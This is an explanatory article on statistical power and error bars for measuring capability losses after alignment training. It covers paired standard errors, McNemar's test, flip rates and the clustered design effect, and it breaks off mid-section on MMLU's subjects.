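# Statistical power and error bars for capability losses measured after alignment training

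## Why does a small benchmark drop after alignment training need an error bar?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further towards helpful, harmless or preferred behaviour, which is called alignment training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out a three-step version that much later work follows. The team at OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict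 those rankings. Finally, the researchers used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the language model until its answers earned higher predicted rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative that requires less computation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

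Alignment training can damage abilities the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 after RLHF did worse than the original on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already raised this concern, with early results that differed by model size. Here, "alignment tax" means the capability a model loses through alignment training, measured as a drop in benchmark accuracy.

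Researchers disagree on whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the tax as a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and evaluation protocols, and recommends measuring utility rather than assuming a loss. Ouyang and colleagues removed much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. If the true tax can be zero, a useful measurement must be able to distinguish a small loss from no loss.

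### One number before, one number after

The usual measurement compares benchmark scores before and after alignment training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then tested it on the same set of benchmarks before and after RLHF, and took the fall in each score as the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax for reasoning models as the drop in performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. Taken literally, this definition makes even one fewer correct answer a tax.

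Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure the drop in a model's mean score after alignment across five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a full set of harmlessness preferences, its mean fell from 76.86 to 71.44, a drop of 5.42 points. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on a small selection of that data, its mean fell from 81.52 to 81.39, a drop of 0.13 points. Their main results table gives both figures to two decimals, without error bars.

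A single coding problem that the model used to solve and now fails could produce nearly the whole reported loss of 0.13 points. HumanEval, the coding benchmark in the average, has 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.61 points on HumanEval and 0.12 points in the average of five benchmarks (own calculation: 100/164, then divided by 5). Each problem is worth slightly more if Kim and colleagues held some back for validation, as they did with part of their data.

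### What a two-point drop contains

If a model answers 620 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly before alignment training and 600 after it, its score drops by 2.0 percentage points, a net loss of 20 questions. The drop is the same whether the model loses 20 correct answers and gains none, or loses 120 and gains 100.

If the benchmark's makers had written a different thousand questions, on the same subjects and of the same difficulty, the net loss might have been 5 questions, or 35, or the model might have improved slightly. The original thousand matter as a sample of the much larger set of questions that someone could have asked. Miller (2024) bases his method on this idea in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", and the score as an estimate of the model's average over all of it, which is what people mean by the model's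 skill.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A has a 50% chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. A gap of two could therefore easily arise by chance, even if each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

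The standard error puts a size on this. It is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that unlimited data would give. For a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, a model with accuracy p on n independent questions has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.60 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points (own calculation). Halving it takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

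A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, so here it runs from 57.0% to 63.0%. If their assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

This interval is for one score, and the drop needs its own. Comparing the two scores' intervals by eye is a poor substitute, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) show in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The standard error of a drop depends on how often the two models disagree on the same question. The table shows the same two-point drop under two plausible assumed rates of disagreement.

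| Assumed standard error of the drop | 95% confidence interval for the drop | p-value | Power to detect a true drop of 2.0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −0.9 to 4.9 | 0.18 | 27% |
| 0.8 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.01 | 71% |

(Own calculation: normal approximation, two-sided test at the 5% level.)

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if alignment training had changed nothing and every other assumption of the test were correct. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty comparisons where nothing changed will still be significant, and these are false positives. The opposite error is a missed effect, a real loss that the test does not find significant. Power is the probability that a test detects a real loss of a given size.

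In the upper row of the table, roughly three in four studies would miss a true two-point loss. The rest would overstate it by nearly half or more, because with a standard error of 1.5 points, only an observed drop of at least 2.9 points reaches significance. The problem extends beyond alignment research. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language-processing test sets are too small for the effects that papers claim on them.

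A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misunderstandings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Two of the errors that Greenland and colleagues list apply directly to the alignment tax. One is reading a p-value of 0.18 as an 18% chance that the training did no harm, when the calculation starts by assuming no harm. The other is taking that p-value as proof that the model lost no capability. The interval in the upper row still includes a loss of 4.9 points, which most developers would want to know about.

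Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, including the assumption that nobody chose the result for presentation because of how it looked. A researcher who runs twelve benchmarks and writes about the one with the largest drop has violated that assumption, so the reported p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

### Three claims behind one number

The sentence "accuracy fell by two points after DPO" can mean three things. The narrowest claim is that this checkpoint (one saved copy of the model's weights) got worse on these questions. A broader claim is that this checkpoint is worse at the skill the questions sample. The broadest is that this training method makes models worse. An error bar shows how much a result could have varied, and the relevant sources of variation differ for each claim. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026)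 reproduces a checklist for authors that includes stating which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the choice of test data or the random starting point of training.

The claim that **this checkpoint got worse on these questions** needs no error bar if the model gives the same answer every time, because 600 is less than 620. But many evaluations let the model pick its words partly at random, so the score varies between runs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports five such runs for each of two DPO-trained models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The models averaged 76.09% and 87.66%, with standard deviations of 0.88 and 0.91 points between runs. If a model varies this much both before and after alignment training, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points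 (own calculation: 0.9 × √2), even on the same questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. Wang points out that it is the only noise that counts when only those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list.

The claim that a checkpoint is worse at a skill needs an error bar that also accounts for the choice of questions. Wang writes the total variance of a score as the variance from choosing questions plus the variance from sampling answers. Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark show only the second, because the questions stay the same. The spread across five runs is therefore a valid error bar for a claim about that benchmark, but it is generally too short for a claim about the skill. The usual calculations can also understate the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing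 which found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Corrected error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as long (own calculation: 1/0.6 and 1/0.4).

The claim that a training method makes models worse needs an error bar across training runs, because a single before-and-after pair is one trial of the method, however many questions the benchmark has. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its examples, and the training seed (a number that starts the random generator) determines the random choices. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) used one DPO recipe with five seeds on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K accuracy averaged 49.76%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points across the seeds. On those figures, a lab that trained once and saw a two-point drop could easily have seen none with another seed.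 *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a smaller spread, of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. Because the spread varies this much, researchers can't assume that a published figure applies to their own method.

A significant difference between two models on a benchmark's questions does not settle whether the training method caused it. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The test found significant differences more often than chance alone would produce on one benchmark, nq, and less often on another, HellaSwag. The models in the nq case did differ in skill, but not because of the recipe. The same difficulty arises in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where models averaged 2 to 4 points lower on benchmarks after the researchers put alignment material into pretraining, an earlier stage than alignment training as defined above. The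 paper calls this a minimal tax and adds that, for some of the models, the reshuffled order of the data may have moved the scores.

### Why small models need particular care

Much of the published evidence on the alignment tax comes from small models (up to about 8 billion parameters), which take little enough compute to train many times. Many of the losses are about as large as the noise. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the alignment tax in a table with one number per model and benchmark. As the strength of alignment rose from 0 to 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.01% to 54.74% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71.39% to 69.31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The GSM8K loss of 2.27 points equals the standard deviation between DPO seeds on the same benchmark in the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment. The recipes and models differ, so we can't conclude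 that this particular loss is noise, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how large the noise can be. On MMLU the same Llama model gained 0.23 points, and without an error bar there is no more reason to believe that gain than the losses.

Some losses are much larger than any reasonable error bar. In that same table, Qwen2.5-7B fell almost 17 points on GSM8K, from 82.22% to 65.50%. *Safety Tax* (2025), which studied larger reasoning models, reports an average loss of 30.91 points after training on one set of refusals and 7.09 after training on a gentler one. Error bars matter most for drops of one to three points, because a reader cannot tell by looking whether a drop that small is noise.

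Small models also pose a problem because many of their scores are close to chance. All the 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Meta-rater* (2025) scored near 25% on MMLU, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports chance-level results on multiple-choice benchmarks for its models of up to 1 billion parameters. These were research models, and a well-trained commercial model of the same size may do better. But if a model already scores at chance, its score on that benchmark can fall almost no further, so a drop of zero is no evidence that alignment training left its capabilities intact.

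## How large is the error bar on a before-and-after difference?

Because the error bar on a drop depends mostly on how many individual answers changed, nobody can work it out from the two benchmark scores alone. An invented example shows how much those changes matter. Suppose a small model takes a test of 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set, and gets 791 of them right, or 60.0%. After alignment training it gets 765 right, or 58.0%. The drop is 26 questions, or 1.97 points. Sorting the questions by result gives four groups:

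| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 691 | 100 |
| **Wrong before** | 74 | 454 |

After training, the model misses 100 questions it used to get right (the losses, b) and gets right 74 it used to miss (the gains, c). The flip rate f is the share of questions the model gets right either before or after training, but not both. Here it is (100 + 74)/1,319, or 13.2%. That rate is an assumption, like the rest of the example.

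### Treating the two scores as separate

The earlier formula for the standard error of one accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), comes from scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is then p, and so is the average squared score, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. In the example, the standard error is 1.35 points before alignment training and 1.36 points after.

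Now suppose that each model had answered its own random set of 1,319 questions. The two scores would then err independently, and the variances of independent errors add up:

SE (unpaired) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ is the accuracy before and p₂ the accuracy after. The result is 1.91 points. Dividing the drop by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.03, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 5.7 (own calculation).

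This unpaired formula is correct when the two models answer separate sets of questions, but before-and-after studies nearly always use the same set twice. If that set contains unusually many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference barely changes. The formula includes this shared variation once for each model, although most of it cancels in the difference, so the error bar is too wide.

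### Comparing question by question

A paired comparison works with the change on each question. Let D be the score before minus the score after. It is +1 for a lost answer, −1 for a gained one and 0 where nothing changed. The average of D is the drop, δ = (b − c)/n. The square of D is 1 for every flip in either direction, so the average square is (b + c)/n, which is the flip rate f. Subtracting the square of the average from the average square, as before, gives a variance of f − δ², and therefore

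SE (paired) = √((f − δ²)/n).

In the example, f − δ² is 0.1319 − 0.0004 = 0.1315, which gives a standard error of 1.00 point. Pairing has nearly halved the error bar without any additional measurements. The same drop now has a z-score of 1.97 and a p-value of 0.048, and its 95% interval runs from just above zero to 3.9 points.

For small drops δ² is negligible, so the standard error is close to √(f/n), and more flips mean a wider error bar for the same drop. The earlier model fell from 620 to 600 correct answers out of 1,000. If it lost 20 answers and gained none, the standard error is 0.44 points and the drop is almost certainly not due to chance. If it lost 120 and gained 100, the standard error is 1.48 points and the same drop could easily be due to chance (own calculation).

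The two accuracies barely constrain f. A fall from 791 to 765 correct answers could involve anywhere from 26 to 1,082 flips, which gives a standard error between 0.38 and 2.49 points (own calculation). If the answers before and after training were independent, the flip rate would be 48.4% and the paired and unpaired formulas would give the same result. Using the unpaired formula therefore amounts to assuming that alignment training changed the result on nearly half of the questions.

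Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' scores on individual questions:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂.

In the example, r is 0.73 (own calculation). Miller encourages authors to publish this correlation whenever they compare models, so that readers can compute the paired error bar without the per-question results.

### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a significance test for such data in 1947. If alignment training left the true accuracy unchanged, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which grows as the flips become more one-sided. In the example it is 26²/174 = 3.89. Its square root, 1.97, is a z-score with a p-value of 0.049.

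The number of questions does not appear in this statistic. Adding a thousand questions that both models answer correctly would shrink the drop in percentage points but would not change the p-value. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this to shorten MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by removing questions that were unlikely to flip. In one comparison, little more than half of the questions remained, but they included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips.

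The chi-square version of the test relies on a normal approximation, but a researcher can also compute the probability exactly. With no true change, the number of losses among 174 flips behaves like the number of heads in 174 coin tosses. The chance of 100 or more heads is 0.029. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues use because they only want to know whether a model got worse. Doubling the probability to test for a change in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.058 (own calculation).

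Whether this drop is significant at the 5% level depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test is fair if the researcher decided before seeing the data that a gain would not count as a finding. That is hard to justify for alignment training because scores often rise, so a two-sided test is the safer default. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found substantial gains in mathematics when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

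A gap like the one between 0.049 and 0.058 also appears in real data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag and found a difference of 0.46 points. The chi-square version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054. In simulations with 500 questions, both versions kept the false-positive rate within about one percentage point of 5%. The exact version was slightly cautious, with a median power of 76% against 79% for the chi-square version, because the number of flips is always a whole number and the exact test's false-positive rate therefore usually falls a little below 5%.

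In the invented example, one more right-to-wrong answer would have lowered the exact two-sided p-value to 0.049 (own calculation). It would be a mistake to report a capability loss in one case and none in the other. The interval is more useful because it shows that the data fit anything from practically no loss to a loss of almost four points.

### Flips in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether compression harms language models. Compression stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model runs faster and more cheaply. Comparing a model with its compressed version resembles comparing a model before and after alignment training, because one model derives from the other and both answer the same questions. The team tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They tested versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct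 on only five of these, with 20,282 questions. They left out the mathematics benchmark because a problem with reading the answers pushed even the original model's score close to zero.

When the unchanged 8B model was run twice with the same command, 331 answers (1.3%) flipped, 328 of them on the mathematics benchmark. The model always picked its most likely next word, so the answers should have matched, but small differences in how computers round numbers can grow until the model writes something else. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which should also make no difference, flipped 2.4 to 2.8% of answers. None of these changes produced a significant loss.

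The table compares the rerun with four of the compressed versions. The p-values come from the exact one-sided test with all questions pooled. Pooling was one of three ways the team combined the benchmarks.

| Comparison with the original | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Drop (points) | SE | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, second run | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
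| 8B, 8-bit floating-point version | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and its cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention and its cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00001 |

For the loss of 0.79 points, the unpaired formula would give a standard error of 0.44 points and a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 (own calculation). Pairing reduces the standard error to 0.19 points, less than a quarter of the loss. With the same flip rate but only 1,319 questions, the standard error would be 0.83 points, and a loss of 0.79 would be unremarkable even with pairing (own calculation).

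The flip rate by itself is a poor sign of damage. Dutta and colleagues earlier proposed treating a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning. Two of the 8B versions in the table flipped about 9% of answers, but in one of them the gains and losses balanced, so its accuracy did not fall. The two 70B versions had 848 and 847 flips, but the second's accuracy dropped twice as much because more of its flips were losses.

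Kübler and colleagues present the smallest loss, about 0.3 points on the 70B model, as proof of how sensitive their method is. The evidence for it is much weaker than for the other losses, including the loss of 0.61 points on the same model. Its one-sided p-value is about 0.025, which doubles to just above 0.05 for a two-sided test. The team also tested 13 compressed versions, so one p-value that low would not be very surprising even if none had got worse.

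### How many answers does alignment training flip?

Compression is not alignment training, and a flip rate measured for one need not hold for the other. A rule of thumb from Wang offers a starting point for models in general. He compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models across many benchmarks and found that, for most pairs with similar scores, the paired variance is about as large as the variance of one model alone:

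f − δ² ≈ p(1 − p).

For a model with 60% accuracy, this implies a flip rate of about 24%. It also means that the standard error of the drop is roughly that of a single score. In the invented example, this standard error is 1.35 points, which gives a z-score of 1.46 and a p-value of 0.14 (own calculation).

Wang explains the pattern with a simple statistical model. Each question has its own probability u of a correct answer, which two models of similar skill share. If they answer independently, they disagree on that question with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang assumes that u follows a Beta distribution across questions, with mean p, the average accuracy, and variance p(1 − p)/2. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over all questions then gives exactly p(1 − p). Half of each model's variance comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, which is common to both models and cancels in the difference. The other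 half comes from chance on individual questions, and adding these halves for the two models gives a variance of p(1 − p), the same as for one model alone.

Data from models of the relevant size agree with the rule on average. Kotawala used published per-question results from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, giving 40 comparisons. An unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, while Wang's rule implies 2 times as many. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so the rule can be well off for a particular pair. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B come from different companies, but their gap and p-value on HellaSwag imply a flip rate of only about 5.4% (own calculation). Eight of the comparisons were between Llama-3-8B or Gemma-7B and its own instruction-tuned version, but the median pools these with the other 32.

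The error bar on the difference between a model and its fine-tuned descendant may well be smaller than the rule predicts. The derivation assumes that the two models answer independently once the difficulty of the question is fixed. But a descendant starts from its parent's weights, so it will often repeat the parent's mistakes and lucky correct answers, and these also cancel in the difference. The compressed models in the table fit this explanation. Their flip rates stayed at 9% or below, while Wang's rule would give about 24% at the 8B model's accuracy of 42.4%. Wang's data fit it too. For two training runs that began from one checkpoint, the choice of questions added little noise compared with the random sampling of answers.

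Heavy retraining is the first of three things that can remove this advantage. Kübler and colleagues also tested a version of the Llama-3.1-8B base model after developers had removed many of its weights and trained it further to recover performance. It flipped 21.0% of answers, close to the 22.0% that Wang's rule gives at the base model's accuracy of 32.7% (own calculation).

The second source of noise is random sampling, which makes a model's answers to the same question vary between runs. For one experiment, Kübler and colleagues deliberately set the randomness high enough for the unchanged 8B model to flip about 20% of its MMLU-Pro answers from run to run. At that setting, a small change from alignment training would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

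Long answers flip more often than short ones. With 8-bit attention, the 8B model's answers flipped on 7.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions in the main test suite, but on 15.5% in a version that required written-out answers. Written reasoning probably gives a small numerical difference more chances to change the answer. GSM8K also requires written solutions, so a flip rate measured on multiple-choice tests may be too low for it.

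Harmon and colleagues come closest to measuring flips from alignment training. They counted right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning of base models led to low or moderate losses, largest in knowledge and culture, and moderate gains, mainly in mathematics. Light reasoning training of models that were already instruction-tuned changed little in either direction. Flip rates therefore seem to depend on how much training a model receives. But their main measures subtract an allowance for lucky guesses, so the adjusted losses and gains do not add up to f. They also sampled answers with some randomness, which adds flips.

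Other published rates with similar names measure different things. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifier updates, defines the "negative flip rate" as the share of all test items that go from right to wrong, which would be 7.6% in the invented example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name but divides by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 12.6%. The paired formula needs both losses and gains, and neither rate includes the gains. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that 6.4 to 56.1% of questions were right at some checkpoint during fine-tuning and wrong at the end. This counts answers that were right only briefly during training, so it cannot replace a comparison of the model before and after training.

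Without per-question results for the model being evaluated, any flip rate for alignment training is an assumption. The next table shows how much the error bar depends on that rate. Each row assumes a drop of exactly 2.0 points from 60% accuracy on 1,319 questions and uses a flip rate from one of the cases above.

| Assumed flip rate | Where the rate comes from | SE of the drop | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
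| 4.2% | 70B model, 8-bit attention | 0.56 points | below 0.001 |
| 9.0% | 8B model, 8-bit attention | 0.83 points | 0.02 |
| 12.6% | 8B model, 4-bit weights | 0.98 points | 0.04 |
| 21.0% | 8B base model, pruned and retrained | 1.26 points | 0.11 |
| 24.0% | Wang's rule at 60% accuracy | 1.35 points | 0.14 |
| 48.4% | unrelated answers (the unpaired formula) | 1.91 points | 0.30 |

(Own calculation: paired formula, normal approximation. Kübler and colleagues measured the first four rates on their own benchmarks.)

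A drop that is clear evidence of a loss at a flip rate of 4% is weak evidence at 21%. Wang's rule is a reasonable default for a paper that reports only two accuracies. It will usually be too cautious for light alignment training, but much less so than treating the two scores as independent. All of these error bars assume that the questions are independent, so they are too short when questions come in related groups.

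### Software

Researchers can count the flips in their own results instead of assuming a flip rate. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used benchmarking program, records whether a model got each question right. It also prints a standard error for each score, but combining two of these as if they were independent gives the unpaired error bar. Kübler and colleagues have released a script that reads the harness's per-question results and computes the exact one-sided test and the paired standard error. Inspect, another evaluation framework, has a built-in function for the standard error of a single score.

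*evalci* compares two models in one function call from a table with one row per question and model, and it can read the harness's files directly. It offers McNemar's test, a permutation test and a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times to estimate how much the difference varies. For comparisons with 25 or more flips, the McNemar test switches from the exact calculation to a chi-square approximation with a small correction. This approximation also gives 0.058 in the invented example (own calculation). Kotawala's package, llm-power, calculates whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect a given gap.

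Standard Python libraries can do the basic calculation. SciPy's `binomtest` returns the exact p-value from the number of losses and the total number of flips, and statsmodels' `mcnemar` runs the test on the table of four counts. The choice of method rarely matters much with a few hundred flips. Wang shows that the direct variance formula, the bootstrap and a coin-toss test on the flips give practically the same answer.

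## What happens when benchmark questions are related to each other?

The error bars so far treat every question as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, which statisticians call clusters. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or roughly 16 per passage. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so a tenth question about that passage adds less information than a first question about a new one. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail in the others too. SQuAD and DROP, two of the tests used in the early reports of an alignment tax in GPT-3, both consist of clusters.

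### Adding up the changes within each passage

Miller corrects the standard error of a single score by adding a term for related questions:

SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score on the whole test, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The product is positive if the model gets both questions right or both wrong, and negative if it gets only one right. If the answers within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays about the same. If the answers within a passage always agree, each passage counts as a single observation.

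For a before-and-after comparison, Miller applies the same idea to D, the change on each question:

SE (paired, clustered) = (1/n) √(Σ Tₖ²),

where Tₖ is the sum of D − δ over all questions in cluster k. (Miller writes this as a sum over pairs, which gives the same result.) Because the formula adds up the changes in a passage before squaring, a loss and a gain in the same passage largely cancel, while two losses count four times as much as one.

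Suppose a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model's correct answers fall from 620 to 600 because 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the drop would be 1.00 percentage point and the p-value just under 0.05. The table shows what happens when the same 100 changes are spread differently across the passages.

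| Where the flips fall | SE of the drop | 95% confidence interval | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip in each passage | 0.98 points | 0.1 to 3.9 | 0.04 |
| Two losses in each of 30 passages, two gains in each of 20 | 1.40 points | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0.15 |
| Ten losses in each of 6 passages, ten gains in each of 4 | 3.16 points | −4.2 to 8.2 | 0.53 |

(Own calculation: paired clustered formula, normal approximation.)

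McNemar's test gives the same p-value for all three rows because it only counts flips, so it should not be used alone on a clustered benchmark. One alternative is a bootstrap that redraws whole passages instead of single questions. *evalci* offers this bootstrap as a separate function.

### The design effect

Miller's formula needs the result on every question. For planning a study, or for reading one that reports only averages, survey statisticians use a simpler approximation called the design effect:

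design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same cluster. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by its square root. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

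In the table's middle row, the variance is 1.97 times what it would be with independent questions, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.11. The 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 510 independent ones. In the bottom row, ρ is 1, and they give as much precision as 100 independent questions, one per passage (own calculation).

A weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of ρ = 0.1, where the design effect is 1.9 with 10 prompts per cluster and 3.4 with 25. A design effect of 3.4 makes the effective sample size 71% smaller than the nominal one.

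*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the approximation on a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with only ten templates they contained the true score just 51% of the time.

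Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The measured ratio was about 3.5. The two differ because each draw of 100 templates included a large share of those available, so the draws varied less than draws from an unlimited supply would. Each problem's score was an average over 16 attempts, which removes much of the randomness in single answers, so ρ would be lower with one attempt per problem.

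The correlation between related questions, ρ, differs greatly between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.037 between tasks from the same project. Across the 129 systems he compared, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. A ρ measured on one model and benchmark is therefore only a rough estimate of ρ for another.

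### How much information do real benchmarks contain?

Miller measured how much clustering matters for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The third, RACE-H, tests reading comprehension with a few questions per passage.

| | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
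| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

(Standard errors in points. Own calculation for the last two columns: questions divided by the squared ratio, and ρ as if all clusters were the same size.)

DROP has almost four times as many questions as MGSM, but only about one and a half times as much information. The 16 or so questions on each DROP passage give less information than two independent questions would. The implied correlation ρ for DROP is probably too high, because the clustered standard error also increases when passages have different numbers of questions, and the calculation counts all of that increase as correlation.

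The ratio for a drop in score can be quite different from these ratios, which apply to the scores themselves. Much of the correlation in scores comes from some passages being harder than others, and that shared difficulty cancels in a paired comparison. If training then flips answers more or less at random, the ratio for the drop will be close to 1.

It could also be larger than the ratio for scores. A model that has learned to refuse violent requests might start refusing every question about a passage on a war, which would turn all its previously correct answers there into losses at once. We can tell which of these happened only from the question-by-question differences.

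The choice of ratio can determine whether a lower score on DROP is statistically significant. With a flip rate of 13% and independent questions, a 2.0-point drop would have a standard error of 0.37 points and be very strong evidence of a loss. If the ratio of 3.05 applied in full, the standard error would be 1.12 points and the p-value 0.07 (own calculation). Readers can't tell which standard error is closer to correct when a paper reports only two average scores on DROP.

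### Several answers to the same question

When researchers ask a model each question several times, the repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller warns against treating these answers as independent, and recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages.

One of Miller's examples assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives two answers to the same question a correlation of 1/3. On that assumption, five answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 questions (6,595 in total) give about as much information as single answers to 2,830 independent questions. Treating all 6,595 as independent would make the standard error about a third too small. However many times each question were repeated, the effective sample size could not exceed three times the number of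 questions (own calculation).

Results can also be related when a lab trains several models with different seeds and tests them all on one benchmark, since the models may get worse on the same questions. Averaging each question's score across the models keeps the question as the unit of analysis, but the resulting error bar doesn't measure how much the loss would vary with a new training run.

### Are MMLU's subjects clusters?

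MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. A model may be much better at some subjects than at others, which looks like the kind of correlation that requires a clustered standard error. With groups this large, whether to cluster by subject makes a big difference to the standard error.

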